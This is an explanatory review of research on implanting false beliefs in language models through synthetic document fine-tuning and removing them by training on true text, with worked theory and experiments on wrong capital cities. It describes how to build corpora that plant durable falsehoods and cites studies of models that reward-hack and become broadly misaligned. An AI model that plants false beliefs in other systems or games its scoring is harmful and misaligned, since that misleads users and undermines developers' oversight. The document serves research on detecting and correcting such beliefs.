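# Removing an Implanted False Belief from a Language Model by Training on True Documents

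## How a false belief is implanted, and what removing it would mean

A large language model is a neural network that learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word. What it can later state about the world comes from that text and is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training does not check whether the text is true. When developers train a finished model a little further (fine-tuning) on documents that take a falsehood for granted, the model often comes to assert the falsehood and reason from it. Researchers do this deliberately with synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), training the model on many machine-written documents that all presuppose one chosen claim. They have studied fairly closely how SDF implants a false belief, but have tested far less whether training on accurate documents removes it.

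Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, count a model as believing a fact when it behaves as if the fact were true. In this sense, an implanted belief is a false claim that a model asserts and uses because of later training. This definition doesn't depend on whether machines have minds.

Developers have reason to care about removal because text from the web contains plenty of misinformation. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a model on Facebook posts from January 2020 which claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during that summer's bushfires. In fact, the police had taken some kind of legal action against 183 people and had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. Fifteen of 36 answers about the fires from models trained on the posts included claims of arson arrests,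 compared with 1 of 36 from models trained on neutral text. A developer who finds such a claim in a model would much rather continue training it on accurate documents than train a new model from scratch.

Safety researchers, for their part, implant false beliefs deliberately. They may want a model to believe that nobody is evaluating it, to see whether it behaves differently. Or they build a "model organism", a model with a known peculiarity on which they can try out methods of detection. Afterwards they may want an ordinary model back. (Some developers would hope that removal fails: they use SDF to replace hazardous knowledge with plausible falsehoods, and want the falsehoods to stay.)

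### From one false claim to 40,000 documents

The standard method for implanting a false belief comes from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which adapted an earlier pipeline. One false claim it uses is that cakes are usually baked at 450°F (about 230°C), when the usual temperature is 350°F (about 175°C).

Implanting a false belief starts with a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. It supplies background, supporting reasons and consequences. For the cake claim, these might include the dark crust and quick, even rise that one of the synthetic training texts attributes to the hotter oven. A false claim on its own contradicts other things the model has learned, and the context resolves those contradictions in advance. If the claim were that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, for instance, the context would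 have to address the length of the year.

Another language model then turns this description into a corpus. It lists types of document (textbooks, news articles, academic papers), comes up with ideas for documents of each type, writes the documents in full, then criticises and revises its drafts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a variant with 11 key facts, 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type. This gives 33,000 ideas, each of which yields between one and ten documents.

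Slocum and colleagues mixed 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also put a short marker at the start of each synthetic document and excluded it from the training objective. Without these two measures, the model brings up the topic in unrelated answers. For example, it might mention oven temperatures in an answer about careers. The web pages dilute the topic, and the marker gives the model a cue to associate with bringing it up.

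The last step is the fine-tuning itself, on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. The objective is the one used in the model's original training: predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) from those before it. Adjusting all 70 billion weights would take a great deal of memory, so Slocum and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This technique freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Where a layer has a weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, LoRA makes the layer compute with

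$$W + sBA,$$

where *B* has *d* rows and only *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *s* is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes *A* and *B* alone. The standard recipe sets the rank *r* at 64. For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 that means about one million trainable numbers in place of 67 million.

A developer who still has the LoRA matrices *A* and *B* stored separately can detach them and recover the original model exactly. Corrective training, meaning further training on documents or statements that give the true version, is of practical use when detaching them is no longer an option. The developer may have merged the matrices into the weights and lost the original, or may have since trained the model on other things and want to keep what it learned.

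Slocum and colleagues tried implanting beliefs with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, and kept growing with more documents, most of all for implausible claims. The full set of 40,000 runs to about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 per claim to generate. For the more plausible claims, many passes over a smaller set worked about as well. But for one implausible claim, the belief rate on open questions fell from 80% to 50% when they replaced 40,000 distinct documents with repetitions of 2,000.

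The researchers put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Even so, belief fell only for the most implausible claims. A corrective document that repeats the falsehood in order to deny it might therefore not weaken the belief.

### Three tests of belief depth

A model that answers "450°F" may have learned only a phrase. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured belief depth, which is how far the model uses a claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally as it represents genuine knowledge. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, at four levels of plausibility. Egregious claims, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity, contradict basic knowledge. Subtle claims, such as that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air, sound right to a non-specialist. The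 other two levels are false reports of events shortly before and shortly after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. For comparison, they tried persuasive prompts and AlphaEdit, a knowledge-editing method that replaces a stored fact by making a small, targeted change to the weights.

*Generality* is whether a model uses the implanted claims in practical tasks and indirect reasoning. The researchers asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, or asked it about temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakery kitchens. They also gave it Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations with several steps. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance, which depends on how long ovens last, and so on how hot they run. A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the false or the true version better. The researchers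 dropped answers it found ambiguous, so the rates exclude them. SDF models used the implanted claims at high rates in practical tasks, except for egregious claims, and also used them in the more indirect reasoning. Prompted models did about as well, but AlphaEdit largely failed.

Beliefs implanted by SDF are more *robust* than those induced by prompting. One test told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught", and then asked about the claim. In another, the model had to find the error in a text that agreed with the claim. In a third, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave way, while SDF models mostly kept to the falsehood and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. Longer reasoning did not consistently weaken belief either, in a test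 with six claims implanted in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The test tried four ways of lengthening the reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens. The model changed its position within a single chain of reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer.

The exceptions are mostly egregious claims. The gravity model applied the inverse-cube law when it solved physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A claim's plausibility to the original model, measured as the probability that model gave to the false option, accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most measures.

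One intervention, a simulated web search that returned a full account of the true version, did substantially reduce the SDF models' belief. But a search that returned a false account pushed the untouched model towards the falsehood to a comparable degree, so the result mainly reflects how strongly these models follow the text in their context. The search also leaves the weights unchanged, and removing the belief would require changing them.

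*Internal representation* concerns what happens inside the network before it gives an answer. The researchers completed a multiple-choice question about cakes with each temperature in turn and applied a linear probe to the model's activations (the intermediate values it computes). A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to separate true statements from false ones. Ordinary probes mostly classified the implanted version as true, though a stricter probe could still identify all but the most plausible falsehoods.

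### Newer evidence on depth

In 2026, Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 SDF models, each a separate copy of the much smaller Qwen3-8B trained on 10,000 documents about one false fact. They compared these with models trained to accept any fact placed in a special field of the prompt. The SDF models kept to the falsehood more often, both when challenged and when a question assumed the truth. When the researchers decoded activations from the middle of the network into words, terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared while an SDF model processed a falsehood it had never trained on, but largely did not appear for its own implanted falsehood. The training therefore seems to have implanted a specific belief without removing the model's general ability to notice errors.

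Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, give more reason for doubt. They wanted a model to believe that reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task) is compatible with good conduct because it helps developers find flaws. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents supporting this belief, which contained about 200 million tokens. The model passed tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues, which included direct questions, related tasks, hostile prompts and debate. Jose and Stastny then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding problems where it could cheat.

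Models that learn to cheat in this way tend to become worse behaved in general. A prompt during training which says that cheating is acceptable prevents this, so really believing it should too. But after learning to cheat, the SDF models scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on an index of misaligned behaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had the same training but had never seen the documents. In a further experiment, documents that tied reward hacking to particular ethical stances steered the outcome as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF works well for forming new associations but poorly for overriding old ones.

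That conclusion rests on one base model and on a claim about what is acceptable, rather than a factual claim such as an oven temperature. Jose and Stastny also suggest that the documents may have strengthened the link they were meant to break. Still, the experiment shows that an old association can keep influencing a model that passes every behavioural test of the new belief. The truth may therefore survive in a model with an implanted falsehood, which could make correction easy, but the falsehood may also survive after the model's answers have been corrected.

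### What would count as removal

The tests of depth can be run in reverse, and they then give three levels at which a belief might be gone.

| Level | In the cake example | The belief is gone when |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | "What temperature should I bake a cake at?" | the model prefers 350°F, and writes it, however one words the question |
| Dependent reasoning | code for a smart oven; a bakery's maintenance budget | the code and the estimate assume 350°F, with no mention of temperature in the request |
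| Internal representation | a probe applied to statements with each temperature | the probe's results match those for a model that never learned the falsehood |

Even the first level needs some care. A convenient measure is the margin, the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the implanted one:

$$m(q) = \log p(\text{350°F} \mid q) - \log p(\text{450°F} \mid q).$$

A positive margin means that the model prefers the truth on question *q*, but the sign alone doesn't show how strong that preference is. Tian and Rizoiu trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on plain false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", a much cruder method than SDF. The model still preferred the true capital for some countries afterwards, and so passed the test on them, but its average margin on those countries had fallen from 18.4 to 0.15 natural-log units per token, which is close to no preference.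 Some models also wrote the false capital in free text while giving the true one the higher score, so a sound check uses both the margin and the written answer.

An SDF experiment suggests that training can change a model's direct answers (the first level) without equally changing its indirect use of a belief (the second). Slocum and colleagues held the corpus at 40,000 documents and varied only the documents' diversity. Greater diversity hardly affected direct answers but greatly improved performance on the tests of indirect use. If correction works the same way, training on thousands of paraphrases of "bake cakes at 350°F" would correct the model's recipe but leave its maintenance budget wrong. This prediction would need its own experiment.

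If the original model had a correct belief, such as the right temperature for baking a cake, removing the false one can mean restoring it. But the original model had no beliefs about events after its knowledge cutoff, so removing a false report of such an event could mean either returning the model to that state or teaching it something new. Researchers have to specify which they mean.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

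Suppose a model gives the implanted answer, and after training on the truth it gives the true answer but does worse at planning a bakery. The worse planning might be a residue of the false belief, or it might equally be damage from the extra training. To tell these apart, an experiment needs a clean control, meaning a model with the same training except that it never saw the falsehood.

Tian and Rizoiu trained a control model on the same rows in the same order, changing only the capitals named in the target statements so that the statements were true. After training on false capitals, Qwen3.5-9B-Base scored 4.39 percentage points lower than before on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. It scored only 0.31 points lower than the control, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, so almost all of the drop came from further training and not from the false statements.

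SDF needs the same precaution. Sutradhar and Roger found that their SDF models became worse at telling real things from invented ones, although their scores on standard benchmarks held up. A model could lose its false belief about cakes and still have that defect. A control model trained on equally synthetic but true documents would show whether the false content caused the defect.

The correction also needs a comparison, because further training of almost any kind can weaken what a model learned recently. An improvement after training on the truth may therefore not be due to the truth. Replay provides this comparison by giving the model the same amount of further training on ordinary background text that contains neither the false nor the true version of the claim. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) shows how large the effect of further training alone can be, though for misbehaviour rather than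 a false fact. Its models had become broadly misaligned after training on corrupted medical answers, and misbehaved in 28.5% of cases. The rate fell to 2.4% after 107 further training steps on corrected answers and to 14.9% after 107 steps on generic conversations, so about half of the improvement came without any correction. Correct answers to *other* medical questions worked as well as corrections of the original ones, which suggests that a study may also need a comparison with accurate text on neighbouring topics.

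Put together, the two precautions give four models. One starts with the implanted belief (*I*) and one without it (*C*, the clean control), and each receives either correction or replay with the same budget. Tian and Rizoiu combine the four scores *S* on any task into a single number:

$$\Delta = (S_{I,\text{corr}} - S_{I,\text{replay}}) - (S_{C,\text{corr}} - S_{C,\text{replay}}).$$

The first bracket measures the effect of training on the truth, beyond that of further training alone, on the model that had learned the falsehood, and the second measures the same effect on the model that had nothing to unlearn. If correction works, Δ should be clearly positive on direct questions about the claim. It should be near zero on tasks that do not depend on the claim, where a negative value means that correction hurt the misled model's performance more than the clean model's. Δ does not show whether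 any of the falsehood is left. Testing that requires comparing the two corrected models directly, $S_{C,\text{corr}} - S_{I,\text{corr}}$, at each of the three levels.

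## What theory predicts about overwriting a false answer

A model with an implanted false belief gives the false answer too much probability and the true answer too little. Corrective training shifts probability back to the true answer, and a short calculation shows how quickly this should happen in the simplest case. The calculation is an idealised illustration, not a published finding about language models.

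### A question with two answers

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and the model has a separate adjustable score for each. Language models turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which here gives the true answer the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},$$

where the margin *m* is simply the true answer's score minus the implanted answer's.

Training on a true statement lowers the loss −log *p*. Gradient descent, the basic method of training, changes each score in proportion to its effect on the loss, and the learning rate η sets the size of the steps. The true answer's score rises at the rate η(1 − *p*) and the implanted answer's score falls at the same rate, so

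$$\frac{dm}{dt} = 2\eta(1-p) = \frac{2\eta}{1+e^{m}}.$$

The factor 1 − *p* is the model's remaining error. While the model is confidently wrong this factor is close to 1, and the margin climbs at almost full speed. Once the model is right, the factor shrinks exponentially. Integrating gives the training time *T* needed to move the margin from *a* to *b*:

$$2\eta T = (b + e^{b}) - (a + e^{a}).$$

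At a margin of −6, the implanted answer is about 400 times as probable as the true one. Moving from −6 to 0, where the two answers are equally probable, takes about 7 units of training (one unit being 2η*T* = 1). Moving from 0 to +6 takes about 408 units, including 256 for the step from 5 to 6. Flipping the answer therefore takes much less training than restoring full confidence in the true one.

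By symmetry, implanting the falsehood in a model that started at +6 took about 415 units of training, so less than 2% of that amount is enough to make the two answers equally likely again. The table compares this misled model with a clean control, which had stayed at +6, as both go through the same corrective training.

| Corrective training (units) | Margin of the misled model | Margin of the clean control |
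|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.0 | 6.0 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| 415 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| 5,000 | 8.5 | 8.6 |

After 30 units, the misled model would pass any test that checks only which answer it ranks higher, but its margin is half the control's. The gap closes with enough training, so a gap that persisted through a very long correction would need another explanation.

The same slowdown appears in other memory networks. *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data* (2026) derives a training signal that decays exponentially as an example's margin grows, so learning concentrates on examples with the smallest margins.

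The calculation is simplified. A real model computes scores from weights shared across many questions and phrasings, rather than keeping a separate score for each question. Probability can also move to a third answer, and learning rates usually fall during training. Common optimisers such as AdamW rescale each gradient by its recent size, which partly offsets the slowdown. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) studies how the choice of optimiser affects how a network learns facts. The figures of 7 and 408 therefore shouldn't be used to estimate how many documents a correction needs. The qualitative prediction that the answer should flip long before confidence returns is more plausible.

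### Counting true and false statements

A cruder theory is that a language model's preference follows the ratio of true to false statements in its training data. In one set of experiments, Tian and Rizoiu kept 465 true statements about each target country's capital and added as many as 1,000 false ones. With 1,000 false statements, the ratio implies a 32% probability for the true capital. Restoring parity would take 535 more true statements, and reaching a margin of +6 would take about 403,000 more.

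On the counting view, too, making the model confident in the true answer takes many documents, but the number needed for parity is quite different because it grows with the number of false statements. If 40,000 synthetic documents had implanted a belief, the model would need about 40,000 true ones to reach parity, ignoring the original training data. If those documents had moved the margin from +6 to −6, the two-answer calculation would give fewer than 700.

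Counting does have a justification when true and false statements are mixed together. If a fraction *q* of the statements is true, each true statement pushes the margin up, each false one pushes it down, and the average effect is

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = 2\eta(q - p).$$

The margin stops changing when *p* = *q*, as the counting model predicts. Tian and Rizoiu's results roughly fit this prediction. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the average preference for the false capital rose from 0.174 with 100 false statements to 0.613 with 1,000, while the counting model predicts 0.177 and 0.683. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed further below the prediction, with 0.570 at 1,000 false statements. Perhaps it had learned the true capitals more firmly in its original training, which the counting model doesn't include. The preference measure also averages over the tokens of each answer, so the close match at 100 statements may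 be partly luck.

Corrective training, however, comes after the false training and contains no false statements. In the equation, *q* is then 1, so the margin does not settle at the overall ratio. The margin starts from wherever the earlier training left it and rises for as long as training continues. Recent data therefore have more influence than earlier data.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues studied this advantage directly in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025). They divided 64,000 fictitious people into groups and trained a small language model on the biographies of one group after another. The model forgot earlier groups much faster than it learned new ones. At very small learning rates, though, it remembered more about the second-to-last group than about the last. Training on corrections at a very small learning rate might likewise fail to displace an implanted belief, although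 the new facts in this experiment did not contradict the old ones.

### Facts as keys and values

Both models treat each question as if it had its own weights. To see what happens when facts share weights, it helps to know roughly how a language model looks up a fact. Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between words, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. In Zucchet and colleagues' account, which draws on earlier research, an early attention layer combines the parts of a name into a single representation. The feed-forward layers use this representation as a key to retrieve stored information about the person, and a later attention layer selects the attribute needed to continue the text.

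The simplest mathematical version is a linear associative memory. Each fact *i* has a key vector *k* for its subject and a value vector *v* for its answer, and one weight matrix stores them all as a sum:

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}.$$

*Birth of a Transformer* (2023) shows that gradient descent produces weighted sums of this kind. In a simple case a single step is enough, according to *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026). Multiplying the matrix by the key of fact *j* (with keys of length 1) retrieves

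$$Wk_j = v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i.$$

The first term is the right answer, and the rest is interference from other facts. Interference is small when keys are nearly perpendicular, as random directions in a high-dimensional space are, and it grows when two subjects have similar keys.

Zucchet and colleagues found evidence that fine-tuning disturbs this kind of memory. They trained a model on biographies of 64,000 fictitious people, then on biographies of new ones. Its recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing the original biographies back in improved the final result but did not prevent the early drop. The model's attention patterns hardly changed, which suggests that the disruption occurred in the feed-forward layers.

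To check, the researchers built a toy network with 256 hidden neurons and no attention, and trained it to map 8,192 random keys to 30 possible values. When they then trained it on new pairs, it showed the same main pattern of loss. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested the idea in a real model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, by teaching it facts it did not know. Training only the feed-forward layers left accuracy on previously known facts at 78.2%, almost the same as training the whole model (78.0%). Training only the attention layers left it at 93.1%, but the model learned almost none of the new facts.

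Feed-forward layers may not be the only place a model stores facts. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) treats attention weights as associative memories too.

### Suppressing an answer without erasing it

In a memory of this kind, the true answer can become the most probable while the false association remains. Suppose the cake model gives 450°F a score of 8, 350°F a score of 2 and every other temperature a score of 0. Corrective training raises the score for 350°F and lowers the score for 450°F by nearly equal amounts, so the two scores have swapped by the time the margin reaches +6. The model then gives 350°F a probability of more than 99%, but 450°F, with a score of 2, is still about seven times as probable as any other wrong temperature. Further training lowers that score very slowly, because the training signal against a wrong answer is proportional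 to the answer's probability.

This is suppression, because the true answer beats the implanted one, 450°F, but the weights still support 450°F more than wrong answers the model was never taught. If 450°F were erased, it would have no more support than in a clean control.

The false answer can also survive because a correction to one phrasing carries over only partly to another. For example, varied synthetic documents might bring the margin to −6 on both a direct question about cakes and a question about a bakery's maintenance budget, with an overlap of 0.4 between the keys of the two questions. If training on only the direct question then raises its margin by 12, to 6, the margin on the budget question rises by 0.4 × 12 = 4.8, to −1.2, and the model's answer to that question would still be based on 450°F.

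Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer a more detailed account of how facts can disappear from a model's answers while remaining in its weights. In their memory each fact has the key

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i,$$

where μ is common to all facts, *e* is specific to one fact and α sets how much the keys have in common. The old facts whose fate they follow have answers in one half of the vocabulary. They then train the network on new facts whose answers all lie in the other half. At first every new fact pushes towards that other half, and through the common part μ the push reaches the old facts too. To a good approximation, the internal state *h* of each old fact moves as

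$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta},$$

where δ̄ is the average error gradient of the new facts. Because this is the same for every old fact, they all move together. Recall of them collapses, but their positions relative to one another hardly change. Even at the lowest point, most of them still rank their correct answer first within its own half of the vocabulary.

Recall of the old facts then partly returns, although the training never repeats them. The network rescales each internal state to a fixed length, so a large shift common to all facts shrinks the part specific to each one. The shift helps while the specific parts of the new facts point to wrong answers. Once they point to the right ones, the shift hurts and gradient descent reverses it. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact accumulate and cause a slower loss of recall that does not reverse.

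Palit and colleagues looked for the same effect in OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained language model. They taught it either random facts about invented people or real facts about products and their manufacturers. Both reduced its recall of old facts, and recall recovered during training only with the invented people. Removing the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the lost facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The model therefore still stored many of the facts it seemed to have forgotten, but could not access them.

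The researchers call their minimal model deliberately extreme, and they tested only one pretrained model. Applying the result to implanted beliefs also takes some care, because the new facts in their study concern different subjects from the old ones, so the specific parts of the keys barely overlap. A correction concerns the same subject as the falsehood and therefore changes the specific association directly. The mechanism gives good reason to expect that neighbouring facts may only be hidden, but weaker reason to expect the same of a corrected falsehood.

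### Predictions for experiments

The true answer should return after far less training than it took to implant the false one. If the two answers instead became equally likely only after about as many true statements as there had been false ones, that would favor the counting model.

When the model first returns to the true answer, the margin for that answer should be well below that of a clean control after the same correction, and the gap should narrow as correction continues. Measuring the margins can test this directly. Unusually fast relearning of the falsehood would be a further sign that the model still stores a trace of it.

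Damage to other facts that share the same weights is harder to predict. Kaplan and colleagues found that it depends on how similar the new facts are to the old ones. Teaching a model that "Bergadena", an invented city-like name, is in Greece led to errors about real cities such as Milan, but when random identifiers replaced the names, even a million new facts caused almost no forgetting. The damage also depends on whether the training material is new to the model. After training only on facts it already knew, the model was 95.8% accurate on other known facts.

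Corrective statements are already familiar to a clean control, so training on them changes it little. In the table above, 415 units of correction move the control's margin by 0.7 and the misled model's by 12, so the misled model's weights must change much more. In a linear memory, some of that change would repair interference left by the false training, and a correction that used the same keys as the false documents could cancel the interference. Real corrective documents use different wording, so some damage should remain. It should be worst for facts that resemble the corrected one and had only a small margin. In the cake example, the oven temperature for biscuits would be more likely to be damaged than the capital of France.

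## Experiments that train on the truth afterwards: whether the answer returns and how much data it takes

Training on true statements has brought back the true answer in the experiments so far, in one case after about a quarter as many true statements as false ones. Most of this evidence comes from Tian and Rizoiu, who taught small language models the wrong capital cities and then the right ones. Their training sentences about the capitals were only 8 to 20 tokens long, and capitals are among the facts that language models learn best. An SDF belief, implanted with thousands of varied documents, may well be harder to correct.

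### Teaching the wrong capital, then the right one

The two main studies both used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but handled the true statements differently during training on the false ones.

In the replacement study, false statements replaced the true ones. Each run had 11 target countries, and each country was given the true capital of another country in the group. Every city therefore appeared as often as in accurate text, but with a different country. The false training adjusted all of the model's weights over 2,048 updates of 1,024 tokens each, or about 2.1 million tokens. Corrective training then repeated this schedule with the true capitals restored.

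In the added study, the true statements stayed in the training corpus. The model trained for three passes on 465 true statements and 1,000 false ones about each target country, along with true statements about 32 other countries. This mix is closer to web text, where misinformation appears alongside accurate information. The false statements had to clearly outnumber the true ones before the model always preferred the false capital. With 500 false statements per country, it preferred the false capital in 54.5% of direct comparisons, and with 1,000 it did so in all of them.

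Both studies used the four-way comparison described earlier, in which misled models and clean controls each received 2,048 updates of either correction or replay. In the added study, replay consisted of 120 geography statements that left out the target countries. Tian and Rizoiu tested the models after 512 and 2,048 updates. To test direct answers, they gave each model the beginning of a sentence, in five wordings per country, and checked whether the true or the implanted capital had the higher probability per token. This gave 55 comparisons per run and 165 across the three runs of each study.

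### Correction compared with replay

Correction restored the direct answers. In the replacement study, the corrected models preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of comparisons after 2,048 updates, and the worst of the three runs got 2 of 55 wrong. In the added study, the corrected models preferred the truth in all 165 comparisons after 512 updates and in 163 after 2,048. The clean controls also averaged 98.8% after the same training, so the two lost comparisons are not evidence that the falsehood was returning.

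Replay did not remove the false belief. In the added study, misled models that received replay preferred the truth in only 9 of 165 comparisons after 512 updates, and in 14 after 2,048. Their written answers got worse. The answers began with the implanted capital on 121 of 165 prompts before replay and on 146 afterwards, and the number rose in every run. Perhaps practice on short geography sentences made the models more likely to answer with a city, and they gave the false capital because it was the one they had learned.

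Written answers are a noisy measure in this study. On two wordings of the question, the clean controls gave the true capital the higher score in 64 of 66 cases but began only 15 of their 66 answers with it. Another 39 answers began with a statement about a different country. So when a corrected model fails to write the true capital, the cause may be unrelated to the falsehood.

In the added study, nearly all of the recovery came from the content of the corrective text rather than from further training itself. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, by contrast, training misaligned models on generic conversations alone produced about half of the improvement. A plausible reason is that generic conversations contain examples of ordinary good behaviour, whereas text about other countries contains nothing about the capital of France.

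Tian and Rizoiu also tried to extend the replacement study to other models and facts, planning nine combinations of three models with three kinds of fact (capitals, atomic numbers and US postal abbreviations). They excluded six before any false training because the clean models failed a decision task that the study also required. Besides Qwen with capitals, that left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with capitals and Qwen with postal abbreviations. Correction restored the direct answers in both, to between 96.4% and 100% in the postal runs. Because they used the decision task to exclude combinations before the false training, they cannot have selected for falsehoods that were easy to correct.

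Some earlier experiments, with one run per model, suggest the same conclusion. Qwen2.5-1.5B and SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, each had 512,000 tokens of false training. After replay four times as long, they still gave the implanted capital in 13 and 12 of 24 direct answers, respectively. During replay, the falsehood also spread to the sentences the models wrote when asked to describe the relation. All 12 were correct before replay, but some contained the false capital afterwards. With correction instead of replay, the models had stopped giving the implanted capital in direct answers by the first test, and all 12 sentences stayed true.

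Only the two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, were tested for whether a correction lasts. After false training on 12 capitals, each model was trained on a further 128,000 tokens of correction, old background text, or fresh background text. With fresh text, Llama still asserted the false capital in 11 of 12 sentences and Gemma in all 12. With correction, both models gave the true capital in all 12. The corrected models then trained on 512,000 tokens that did not mention the target facts, four times as much text as the correction had used. Afterwards, neither model gave an implanted answer on any of 48 factual prompts, although this was a single run for each model.

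The measured result depends on how the question is worded. In a matching run, Llama gave the implanted capital in 6 of 12 answers when the prompt asked for a city, and in 11 of 12 when it asked for a factual sentence. Someone who tested only the first prompt would have thought that the false training had half failed, and could misjudge a correction in the same way. All of these results also concern only direct answers. The corrected models from the replacement study still did no better than chance at decisions that depended on the capitals, and the margins of the corrected models in the added study stayed well below those of the clean controls.

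### How long a falsehood lasts without correction

The replay results fit an older finding about how long false facts survive ordinary training. Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, inserted false facts into PaLM-8B, a Google model, while training it to follow instructions on an unrelated dataset. They then stopped inserting the facts, continued the training, and measured how long the model remembered them.

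The first experiments used simple false facts with one-word answers and inserted each fact 100 times. The model still recalled the answers thousands of training steps after the last insertion. The next experiments used paragraph-length facts, each with four to six keywords that contradict common knowledge, and 200 differently worded versions of each fact. After training with these versions spread over 5,000 steps, the model remembered the facts for another 10,000 steps without seeing them again.

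Far fewer presentations were enough to leave a trace. After 200, 50 or even 10 presentations, the model forgot quickly at first, but then the forgetting levelled off, and the model still recalled some of the keywords 10,000 steps later. Most experiments used only two training examples per step, so 10,000 steps is about 20,000 examples. When a false fact appeared once in every 1,200 steps, the model predicted its keywords perfectly. The long memory also appeared in models from 128 million to 24 billion parameters.

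Facts that conflicted with common knowledge lasted longest. Sun and colleagues made two other versions of each paragraph, one rewritten so that the same keywords made ordinary sense and one with its words scrambled at random. The model forgot both sooner than the false version. Slocum and colleagues found that beliefs in egregious falsehoods were the most fragile, but they tested whether a model would defend a claim when challenged, while Sun and colleagues tested whether it could complete a paragraph it had seen. Both findings can hold, because a model could remember the text of an absurd claim for a long time without relying on it.

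The false facts also affected unrelated answers. After training on a paragraph stating that mammals came to earth 79 million years ago, the model used 79 for the running speed of mammals, the distances they travelled and even their DNA content. Researchers testing a corrected cake model might therefore check whether 450 appears in answers unrelated to ovens.

Sun and colleagues tried to remove the false facts by undoing the smaller weight changes, rather than by training on true facts. Every 500 steps, they compared the weights with those of 500 steps earlier, kept only the largest changes and reversed the rest. At the end of training, they trimmed the total change in the same way. When they discarded 85% of the changes, the false facts almost entirely disappeared, while the model learned its main task about as well as before. This held when they varied the frequency of the false facts by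 a factor of 32.

The method probably works because training on the false facts changed the weights in a direction almost perpendicular to the change from the main task (a cosine similarity of 0.003, where 1 would mean the same direction). By contrast, two successive blocks of false facts changed the weights in similar directions (0.88). If the main task causes the larger changes, trimming removes the false facts first.

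Trimming is less promising for an SDF belief. In an SDF run, the model mainly learns the implanted claim, so the largest weight changes would tend to carry it. Sun and colleagues found that the memory of a false fact survived when they removed the smallest 90% of the changes it had caused, and disappeared when they removed the largest 20%. Trimming also has to happen during the training that introduces the falsehood, or at least requires the weights from before that training. It is therefore more useful as a precaution for developers who suspect that their data contain some misinformation than as a way to correct a model that has already learned it.

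### How much correction was enough

The experiments with capitals give upper limits on how much correction is needed, although they were not designed to find the minimum. The table compares how many times a model saw a true statement about a fact during correction with how many times it had seen the false one.

| Experiment | Correction before the test | True statements per false one | Direct answers that favoured the truth |
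|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement study, Qwen | 2,048 updates | about 1 | 96.4–100% |
| Added study, Qwen | 512 updates | 2 at most | 165 of 165 |
| Single run, Gemma | 128,000 tokens | about ¼ | 48 of 48 |

The replacement study's ratio follows from its design, since the correction used the same schedule as the false training but with true statements. For the added study, the ratio is only an upper limit. The model had seen each false capital 3,000 times (1,000 sentences in each of three passes), and the 512 correction updates could include at most about 6,000 short sentences per country. If some of the corrective text covered anything else, the actual ratio was lower.

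The figure for Gemma comes from a further experiment by Tian and Rizoiu, in which the false training presented each false capital 128 times and the correction presented each true one 32 times. Adding practice on made-up symbolic tasks to the correction made almost no difference to direct answers (47 of 48 correct with the practice, 48 of 48 without it).

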